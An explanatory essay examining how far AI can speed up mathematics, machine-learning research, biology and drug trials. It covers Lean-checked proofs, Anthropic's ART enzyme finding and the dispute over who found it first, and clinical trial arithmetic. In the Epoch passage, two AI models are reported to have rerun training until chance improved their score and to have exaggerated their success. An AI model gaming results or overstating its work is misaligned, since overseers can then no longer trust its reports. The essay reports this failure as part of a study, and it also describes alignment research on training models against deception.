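Alpöge also tried to produce a version of his proof that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it, while an AI reading a page every two seconds would need about six days. Mathematicians still do not know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, although they now know that it is.

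Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last, but experts must still check that the final theorem is the one they wanted, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This is quick when the statement is short, as with the October result on the zeta function, which takes nine lines to state and uses the definition in Lean's standard library. Checking takes longer for hundreds of less familiar problems, each of which needs a specialist to compare the formal statement with the original.

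Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September against how AI companies were approaching their subject. Tao (2026) introduced it on the group's behalf in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that companies use these problems to test their models, while mathematicians solve them mainly to understand something new.

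*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail. The solution to a famous problem usually brings a new method or concept. Mathematicians then discuss and simplify it until students can learn it, which may take decades. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They object that companies announce results too quickly to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by solving problems themselves.

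More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that understanding is the real purpose of mathematics, but argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

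Amodei's prediction depends mainly on whether new discoveries require people to understand the old ones. If they do, human reading speed will limit progress, and the October papers will take many years to have their full effect. If AI can build on its own results, as the papers that cite one another suggest, research can continue while people catch up. Medicine depends less on this kind of understanding; doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

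### Machine-learning research with a clear target

Unlike mathematics, machine-learning research needs experiments. These are computer programs rather than the physical experiments biology needs, and an organization with enough chips can run many at once.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on a task with a clear measure of success. The agents had to find ways of training small language models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, get a score, and share the result with the other four. The researchers kept one test hidden to check whether the methods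 worked beyond the tests the agents were trying to pass.

The best-scoring methods improved the models' behaviour on the hidden test for all ten problems. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

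Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the chips, while one person would cost up to $1,200.

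The agents also benefited from very fast experiments. Five agents need about 30 rounds to make 150 attempts, which would take seven and a half years if each round were a three-month mouse experiment. Running all 150 experiments at once would take only three months, but the agents could not then use the results of one attempt to plan another. Learning from other attempts seems to matter. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results on one problem, the share of the possible improvement they achieved fell from 23% to 17%, though this was a single run. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on bad behaviour that appears only after an AI has worked for days, because each test would take much longer.

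### Choosing what to try

AI did much worse when it had to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test based on SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had to find a technique that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

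GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and the model seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both exaggerated their success. A person would therefore have to check everything they reported, which reduces the time AI saves.

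Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still had trouble carrying out its idea, and neither fully matched its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several experiments failed.

This task also had a precise score, so a clear target can't fully explain why the agents did so well in the study by Chen and colleagues. Those agents could make many quick attempts at problems with plenty of room for improvement, and could adapt methods from a large literature, whereas Epoch's models had to beat a strong method with a new idea. Epoch also set a high standard by choosing a human invention that had already succeeded, and most human researchers given the same task would probably not have invented anything as good. One invention is also too few to establish a general rate.

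In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without using a score. They gave the agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personalities that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional money for experiments.

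The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the researchers' colleagues, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Their main criticisms were that the experiments were poorly chosen and that the conclusions did not follow from them.

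The agents began with hypotheses much like the human authors' but abandoned them after tests that were too small to be conclusive. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults that human reviewers later did. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, but they needed to design better experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

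Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the main faults are hard to attribute to bias, since the AI reviewers identified them too.

### Poor judgement and the returns to intelligence

Both agents in this study finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Thousands of copies with the same habits might have abandoned the same good ideas for the same bad reasons. More copies help when attempts are independent and a computer can identify the best one, but they help much less when every copy makes the same mistake and nobody can easily tell which paper is good.

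These failures show that the AI was not yet the genius Amodei describes, but not that intelligence has low returns. Human researchers made better choices on the same questions and produced much better papers, which suggests that better judgement would have been very valuable. They also had months to work, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

To measure returns to intelligence directly, researchers must hold the task fixed and vary only the intelligence. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The participants' own work probably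 limited the gain, because a better model does not make people think faster. The task had one clear measure of success, so the result may not apply to choosing a research question.

The abilities that AI needs for machine-learning research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the best models met only 65% of Epoch AI's requirements on tasks its staff do regularly, including planning research projects. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

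## AI results in biology, where experiments are needed

In 2026, AI took hours or days to do some of the thinking in biology that had taken specialists weeks, but the laboratory work that followed took about as long as before. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) noted that most recent AI discoveries had come in fields like mathematics, where results are relatively quick to check. A month later, Anthropic announced a discovery that can be used to examine Amodei's argument about CRISPR more closely.

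### The search for new enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system lies beside a row of DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) links to Amodei's essay when it states the project's aim, which was to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries systematic and faster.

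The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Biologists use reverse transcriptases in many laboratory methods, so new ones may be valuable. They usually search for new ones with software that finds relatives of a known system and sorts the results by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this software misses unusual features it wasn't programmed to look for. A human expert might notice them, but nobody can read billions of sequences, and the databases double in size every four years.

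Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The work took 21.5 hours without human input. The often-quoted figure of 950 agents counts separate sessions, which did not necessarily all run at once.

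An agent made the discovery on a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

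A person who spent one minute on each of the 200,000 groups would need about 3,300 hours, or a year and eight months of full-time work. Ordinary software could have shortened the work by discarding most of the groups, but it might have discarded ART too.

People did more of the work after the search. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the scientists directed the later analysis, Claude wrote and ran the code, and people did all the laboratory work. Their tests showed that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them.

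Nobody knows what that is. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on the short RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART can edit genes. The main reason for hope is that the few known systems with the same combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. Amodei wrote that it was not yet clear whether ART would have any use in biotechnology.

Anthropic formed the research group in spring 2026, so the project took at most about six months. The search took less than a day of that, so an infinitely fast AI would have saved less than a day unless it could also have shortened the work that followed.

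CRISPR was at a similar stage in 1987, when biologists had seen the repeats but did not know what they did. The slow part was explaining them, since nobody traced the spacers between the repeats to viruses until 2003 and no paper reported the link until 2005. ART's discoverers should make faster progress because they have much better tools and already know that the array produces RNA. But the search tested only whether AI can notice something odd in existing data. Amodei's example of wasted time was the long delay before anyone saw that CRISPR could edit genes, and AI has not yet produced a comparable insight about ART.

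The search also produced reports much faster than laboratories could follow them up. Suppose a laboratory can work out the function of ten unknown systems a year. The 19 reports from one day of searching would keep it busy for almost two years. If one unknown system in 500 were as useful as CRISPR, the laboratory would need 50 years on average to find one by testing systems in random order. An AI that could tell which systems were worth testing would save decades, while more searching would only add to the number waiting to be tested.

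### The dispute over credit

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had come across the enzymes, which the team called "jumbotrons", in 2022 in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. Bot Mutiny reports that the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished information with it.

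The dispute grew in October, when Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people supplied much more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026) reports that Mestre has decided to stop using Claude and recommends that others look for alternatives.

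Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so Anthropic's statement about published work does not contradict his account. Outsiders cannot yet compare his evidence with Anthropic's.

Both sides may be right, since two groups could have found the same repeats independently, as happened with the link between CRISPR and viruses. In that case, ART would have become public whenever Mestre's team published, and the AI search only made it public sooner. If Claude had somehow learned of the repeats from Mestre's conversations, the search would be poor evidence that AI can notice such things unaided. The other 18 reports could provide a fairer test if biologists checked how many describe real systems that no other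 laboratory was already studying.

Some scientists doubt that noticing the pattern was much of an achievement. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks AI is very good at routine work when experts direct it, and notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Amodei described the discovery as "mostly, though not entirely" Claude's. Feng Zhang, who helped turn CRISPR into a gene editor, called ART intriguing and worth investigating further.

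*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a biologist's argument that finding a strange cluster of genes is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The biologist's post was widely shared, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. This is the criticism that bears most directly on the speed of progress, because if it is right, AI has so far sped up the part of the work that was already fast.

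### One cycle of laboratory work

Laboratory research usually goes in cycles. Researchers design a molecule or an experiment, make what they need, grow cells if necessary, measure the result, analyse it, and decide what to try next. The steps done on a computer are the easiest to speed up.

Anthropic now carries out some of the physical steps itself, in a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and uses outside partners for others. It works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and does not handle germs that can infect people. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, expects real laboratory work to remain the final test in biology for some time, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Built Its Reputation On AI Software* (2026). Amodei has said Claude does not yet operate the equipment but may one day. The powerful AI described in his essay can control laboratory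 equipment from the start.

The company's work on protein design gives actual times for part of a cycle. The aim was to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way. Two Claude models worked on 15 targets and had to propose 30 designs per target in every run. They chose where on the target to attach the binder, used existing specialist programs to generate candidates, and discarded those that looked poor in simulation. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and the models succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets.

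A separate experiment tested how well Claude could analyse measurements of a chemical sample. The table combines the times from both.

| Step | Usual time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing binders | Weeks or months | 24 to 48 hours |
| Making and testing the binders | Weeks | Weeks |
| Measuring a chemical sample | 2 to 10 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Analysing the measurements | 30 to 60 minutes | About 25 minutes |
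| Writing the report | 4 days after the first measurement | Included in the 25 minutes |

Most of the time saved came from not waiting for a busy person to return to the sample, because the analysis itself was not much faster. According to the laboratory's records, a chemist spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on one kind of measurement that took Claude 23 minutes. Some of the four days also went to a further measurement, which Claude correctly suggested but could not have carried out.

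Suppose that designing the binders used to take three weeks, making and testing them three weeks, and analysis and reporting four days, for a total of 46 days. With AI, design takes two days and analysis less than an hour, but the laboratory work still takes 21 days. The whole cycle now takes about 23 days, which is twice as fast. If design used to take three months, the old total was about 115 days and the speedup is fivefold.

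Faster thinking by the AI could not raise these figures much, because 21 of the 23 days are laboratory work. A tenfold speedup of the 46-day cycle would require the laboratory work to take less than three days. Niko McCarty's faster-growing bacteria might save a day or two per experiment, which would shorten the cycle to 21 or 22 days.

Yet biology accounts for only part of the three weeks. The bacteria that make many test proteins grow overnight, but suppliers have to make and ship the DNA, orders sit in queues, and technicians don't work at night. Amodei's prediction therefore depends a good deal on how much automation can reduce these delays.

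### Robotic laboratories

*A Generalized Platform for Artificial Intelligence-Powered Autonomous Enzyme Engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI proposes changes to an enzyme, robots make and test the new versions, and the results guide the next round. The system completed four rounds in four weeks and needed fewer than 500 versions of each of two enzymes. One of the enzymes became 26 times as active at neutral pH.

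If a robotic laboratory could test binders at the same pace, the 46-day cycle would take a week, a speedup of 6.6 times. That would be within the range Amodei needs, but it would apply to only this one step in making a medicine.

Much of the gain from using robots comes from longer working hours. A technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot that never stops can do up to 4.2 times as much at the same speed. This helps when experiments are waiting for a person, but it doesn't shorten a mouse study whose length depends on how fast the mice age.

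The enzyme platform also needs a measurable quantity to improve, such as how quickly the enzyme carries out a known reaction. ART has none, because nobody knows what its enzyme does. Someone must first find out what to measure, perhaps by deleting the array from the virus and looking for a change. A robot could make the deletion, but people or a capable AI would have to decide which changes to look for. Claude's agents scored 3,564 partner families in a day. Even if one test suited every candidate, a laboratory that handled 125 a week, about the most the enzyme platform did for one enzyme, would need more than six months to test them all.

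Other AI systems already help choose the next experiment. Robin, which FutureHouse described in *Nature* in May 2026, reads the literature, interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up tests. In an earlier project, the Virtual Lab, AI agents devised a way to design small antibody fragments against the COVID virus. A scientist who worked on it found their plan creative, reasonable and very fast, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists'*. People still carried out the experiments in both projects.

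Viruses that infect bacteria are among the fastest things to study in biology. The RNA from ART's array was already abundant 15 minutes after infection, so experiments on ART can be quick once the materials are ready. But most of Amodei's medical predictions concern cancer and diseases of ageing and the brain, where the relevant changes take months in mice and years in people. Automation would therefore probably speed up medicine less than results from enzymes and viruses suggest.

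### Measurements that nobody has made

A faster laboratory also produces more data, which matters because analysis can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Suppose medical records show that people with a disease have twice as much of a protein in their blood as other people. The protein may cause the disease, the disease may raise the level of the protein, or ageing may cause both. Records from a thousand times as many patients would give a more precise estimate of the difference, but it would still fit all three explanations. The most direct way to decide between them is to change the amount of protein and see what happens to the disease.

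Amodei says that biological data are plentiful but rarely isolate one effect. An AI could list every explanation that fits the existing data and work out what each one predicts. But if the explanations all predict the same results for everything anyone has measured, even a perfect reasoner cannot choose between them.

Some existing data contain natural experiments. People inherit their genes more or less at random, so a gene variant that alters one protein can act like a trial that has run since birth. For example, people born with a faulty copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and unusually few heart attacks. That finding helped persuade companies to develop drugs that block the protein the gene makes. A better analyst could find more cases like this without new experiments, and genetic databases are growing. But the method works only if a common enough variant changes the right protein.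 It also shows the effect of a lifelong difference, which may not match the effect of a drug started at 70.

Poorly organised data causes a different problem, which is easier to solve. Anthropic's *agents in biology* gives examples of mistakes that can ruin an analysis, such as taking positions from the wrong version of a genome or treating a partial genome as complete. Agents also miss relevant records because databases label them inconsistently. Better databases would fix much of this without new experiments. They would make AI more useful for tasks like the ART search, but they would not reveal what ART does.

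The protein work benefits from an unusually good supply of data. Specialist programs can judge whether a binder is likely to fit because developers trained them on the same kind of measured structures that made AlphaFold possible. Cancer research has no comparable data, as Transformer's sceptical article points out, so a tenfold speedup in protein design would be weak evidence for a tenfold speedup in curing cancer.

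A complete account would need an enormous amount of data. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. A robotic laboratory that could switch off a million pairs a week would need almost four years to test them all, in one type of cell and under one set of conditions. Testing every group of three at that rate would take more than 25,000 years. Testing every combination is impractical, so progress depends on choosing which ones to test.

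### Choosing better experiments

This choice is the best reason to think that intelligence could do more than these calculations imply. The calculations use the same number of experiments however clever the researcher is, but Amodei expects AI to need fewer.

A simplified puzzle shows how large the gain from intelligence could be. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease in mice, switching it off cures them, and each experiment takes three months. Testing one gene at a time would take about 500 experiments on average, or 125 years. Testing all 1,000 at the same time would take three months but require 1,000 groups of mice. A cleverer researcher could switch off half of the genes in one group, see whether the disease disappears, and keep halving the list. That would require only ten groups, but they would have to be tested one after another, which would take two and a half years. An even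 better method is to give each gene a ten-digit binary number and test ten groups at the same time, one for each digit, switching off every gene that has a 1 in that place. After three months, the ten results would give the number of the gene that causes the disease.

A solution this neat is rarely possible in real biology, because a mouse with 500 genes switched off would not survive, and many diseases involve several genes. Still, the example shows that intelligence can reduce the number of experiments and the number that must be done one after another, but not the three months each experiment takes.

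Singh and colleagues' enzyme work is a practical example of this kind of gain. An enzyme of 400 amino acids has 7,600 possible single changes and almost 29 million possible pairs of changes, yet the platform found large improvements after testing fewer than 500 versions. This result does not show how many versions a human expert would have needed to test.

Typically, 10% to 15% of binder designs attach to their targets. The rate was 23% to 27% when Claude worked on all the targets at once, and 35% when it worked on one at a time. At the typical rates, producing 354 binders would have taken about 2,400 to 3,500 designs instead of 1,320. This comparison is rough. Anthropic ran it, and the typical rate comes from projects with other targets, so the true saving may be smaller or larger.

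Testing fewer designs does not necessarily save time, because laboratories test them in batches. If each design has a 12% chance of working, a batch of 30 already has a 98% chance of containing at least one that works. A better designer would produce more binders from that batch but would rarely make a second batch unnecessary. The time saved is greater for difficult targets. For the protein RBX1, only 3.7% of the designs in a public competition worked, compared with 40% of Claude's. At the lower rate, about one batch of 30 in three would contain no binder, and researchers would have to test another. The batch figures assume that each design succeeds or fails independently, so they overstate the chance that a batch contains a binder.

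Greater general ability did not always help. Claude Opus 4.8 designed several binders for TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks, while the more capable Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic does not know why. The two models made a combined 90 attempts at a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface, and neither produced a confirmed binder.

Simulation could replace some experiments. In the binder project, Claude used it to reject poor designs before anyone made them, which helps to explain its high success rate, but between 65% and 77% of the designs it chose still failed in the laboratory. Whether two proteins will stick together is one of the simplest questions in drug development, and researchers have unusually good data on it. They have far less data on whether a new molecule will reach the right tissue or cause side effects years later, so simulations of a whole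 patient are likely to remain much less reliable.

Anthropic points out that binders this small are not yet a standard kind of drug, and that strong attachment to the target is only the first step in developing any drug. It adds that many obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations rather than in science.

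## Clinical trials, regulation and the adoption of new medicines

Medicines that worked much better than today's would shorten many clinical trials by years, because researchers need far fewer patients to detect a large benefit. Companies would still have to prepare hospitals, watch for side effects and, in slow diseases, wait for the illness to develop. Amodei blames "a lot (though by no means all!)" of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. Average times for each stage of testing give a rough idea of how much of the slowness weak drugs explain.

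### The stages of testing

In Phase I, doctors give a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase II they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators then review the results. In 2021 the American trade group BIO published widely used averages for these stages, based on the previous decade.

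| Stage | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% |

Other estimates are shorter, including the seven to eight years Amodei gave in June 2026. They differ in which drugs they count and whether they include regulatory review.

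Weak drug effects can't explain much of the length of Phase I, which mainly tests safety, or of the regulatory review. Together these stages take 3.6 of the 10.5 years. If stronger drugs made Phases II and III ten times shorter, the total would fall to about 4.3 years, a speedup of 2.4 times. Even if those phases took no time, the speedup would be only 2.9 times. Amodei's figure of about one year therefore requires shorter safety testing and review too.

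### How a large effect shortens a trial

Patients vary, so two groups will differ a little even if the drug does nothing. Statisticians measure a drug's effect, *d*, as the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. With *n* patients in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(2/*n*) on this scale.

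Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both standards, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the first standard and 0.84 for the second. Rearranging gives:

patients per group = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

A trial needs about 392 patients per group to detect a small standardised effect of 0.2, and about 25 per group to detect a large one of 0.8. If ten hospitals each enrol two patients a month, recruiting the 784 patients for the first trial would take more than three years, and recruiting the 50 for the second would take two and a half months. So Amodei is right that trials are much slower when drugs have weak effects.

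In an early trial of the leukaemia drug imatinib, sold as Gleevec, 53 of 54 patients on an effective dose saw their blood counts return to normal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 2001, a little under three years after the first patient took it. That is much less than the average time, but still nearly three times Amodei's figure, even though doctors could see the benefit within weeks.

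### What takes time anyway

A trial of 50 patients, 25 of whom take the drug, reveals little about safety. If a side effect occurs in one patient in ten, there is a 7% chance that none of the 25 will have it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people.

Before a drug for long-term treatment of a non-life-threatening condition is approved, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken it, at least 100 of them for a year. Testing such a drug in people under these guidelines takes more than a year even if it works perfectly. Regulators also normally expect a year of data on the drug's stability in storage. Companies can collect this data during the trials, but only after they have settled how to make the drug.

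Recruitment becomes a problem again with the larger safety group, because the same ten hospitals would need more than six years to enrol 1,500 people. With 100 hospitals, it would take about seven and a half months, but more hospitals mean more contracts, ethics reviews and staff to train. According to Nordqvist's *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026), a September 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* describes how AI could help find participants and decide sooner which treatments deserve further testing, but cautions that the tools still need validation.

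Researchers testing a preventive drug have to wait for people to fall ill. Teslo reports that final-stage osteoporosis trials usually follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. A drug that prevented every fracture would need a much smaller trial. If the drug had no effect, there would be only about a 3% chance of the first six fractures all happening in the same group. If 1% of untreated people broke a bone each year, a trial with 600 people in each group would see six fractures in the untreated group in a year, on average. At a rate of 0.1%, it would need 6,000 people in each group.

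That calculation assumes the drug works from the first day. Alzheimer's disease begins in the brain 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, so a treatment that stops it at the start might have to begin at age 50. Very few people that age develop symptoms in the following decade, with or without treatment, so researchers would learn little from even an enormous trial within Amodei's period.

Doctors can avoid some of the waiting by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts the later benefit. Bone density is the obvious choice for osteoporosis, but the FDA accepted it only in December 2025, after a 12-year effort. Teslo blames the delay on trial data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for something every competitor could use, and a long and unclear approval process. AI could have done the statistics quickly, but the companies would still have had to agree to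 share their data.

Surrogate endpoints can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted death. When researchers later tested the drugs against a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. Any new marker of ageing could mislead in the same way.

Long trials also discourage companies from starting to develop treatments. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early signs of benefit, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If AI speeds up discovery and trials stay slow, companies will probably put the extra effort into diseases where trials give quick results, and ageing would be among the last to benefit.

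### The COVID vaccines

The nine months that Amodei cites for the COVID vaccines match the time Moderna took to get from its first injection, in March 2020, to emergency authorisation that December. Pfizer and BioNTech did the same in less than eight months, but did not receive full FDA approval until August 2021, about 16 months after their first injection.

Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally take one after another. Moderna began Phase II before it had published the results of Phase I, and began Phase III while Phase II was still running. Regulators reviewed trial data as it came in. Companies also produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government spent billions of dollars on purchases and manufacturing, so companies would lose less if a vaccine failed.

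Much of the scientific work was already done. Earlier decades had produced the altered mRNA and fatty bubbles, and researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had learned how to hold the spike protein on the virus's surface in the right shape. Moderna and its government partners settled on a design within days of seeing the new virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing therefore took up almost all of the 11 months between the genome and authorisation, and a faster designer could not have shortened them.

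The trials were also fast because the pandemic made infections common. Pfizer's main analysis covered about 36,000 people and counted 170 cases of COVID. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group, where fewer than 1% of people fell ill. If the virus had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed ten times as many people, or ten times as long, to count the same number of cases. For comparison, a trial of a tuberculosis vaccine that began in 2024 was expected to need up to 20,000 people and about five years.

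An ordinary trial could hardly have finished in the roughly two months Amodei suggests as a better target. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart and counted cases only from a week after the second, which would have left about a month for finding a dose, waiting for infections and reviewing the results. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been much faster. When British researchers did this to 34 unvaccinated young adults in 2021, 18 became infected. At that rate, a trial of a vaccine that worked 95% of the time would probably have found about one infection among 25 vaccinated volunteers and 13 among 25 unvaccinated ones.

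Such a study would have shown little about older people or rare harms. Even the trials of 30,000 people or more did not reveal that the mRNA vaccines occasionally inflame the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors noticed this in 2021, after millions of injections. In a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, approval on less evidence might still have saved many lives. The case for such approval is weaker for a drug that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing.

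Companies could overlap trial phases and build factories early for other diseases if someone agreed to pay for the failures, but they cannot recreate the conditions provided by a fast-spreading infection with a known target and symptoms that appear within days.

### One year per attempt, or seven

The table compares the one year Amodei allows for each of his "few tries" with the three years imatinib took and the more usual seven. It assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

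| Time per attempt | Three attempts in a row | Attempts that fit into ten years | Chance of a success in ten years if 10% of attempts work | If 50% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 10 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 3 years | 9 years | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 7 years | 21 years | 1 | 10% | 50% |

Better drugs would help even if trials stayed slow, because researchers would need fewer attempts. But if each attempt takes seven years, finishing within ten years of powerful AI's arrival requires the first attempt to succeed almost every time and to begin within the first three years.

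Companies can also test several drugs at once. If ten drugs each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will have succeeded after seven years. But because the trials run at the same time, companies can't use what they learn from one drug to improve the others, and if all ten rest on the same wrong theory of the disease, they will probably all fail.

A failure can also take less than seven years. Teslo distinguishes small early trials, which researchers run mainly to learn, from the large later ones that confirm a result. If two drugs fail in one-year learning trials and a third goes through the full seven years, the series takes nine years instead of 21. This is the best way to reconcile "a few tries" with today's approval times, but it works only if small trials start quickly.

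In Australia, a hospital ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the company only has to notify the national regulator. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review them. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast. She adds that AI needs the data from such trials to design better drugs, because animal results often do not predict results in people.

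Even with quick early trials, the benefits would come late in the period. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* argues that AI will come too late to help medicines already in testing. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 and human testing still took seven years, the first drugs it designed would reach patients in 2034 at the earliest. Until then, new medicines would be ones that people or weaker AI had already chosen.

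### AI-designed drugs so far

In *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interviewee argues for AI-designed drugs by saying that nobody would want to fly in an aeroplane designed by hand, yet all our drugs are designed that way. But engineers still test-fly aeroplanes, even though they can simulate them far more reliably than anyone can simulate a patient.

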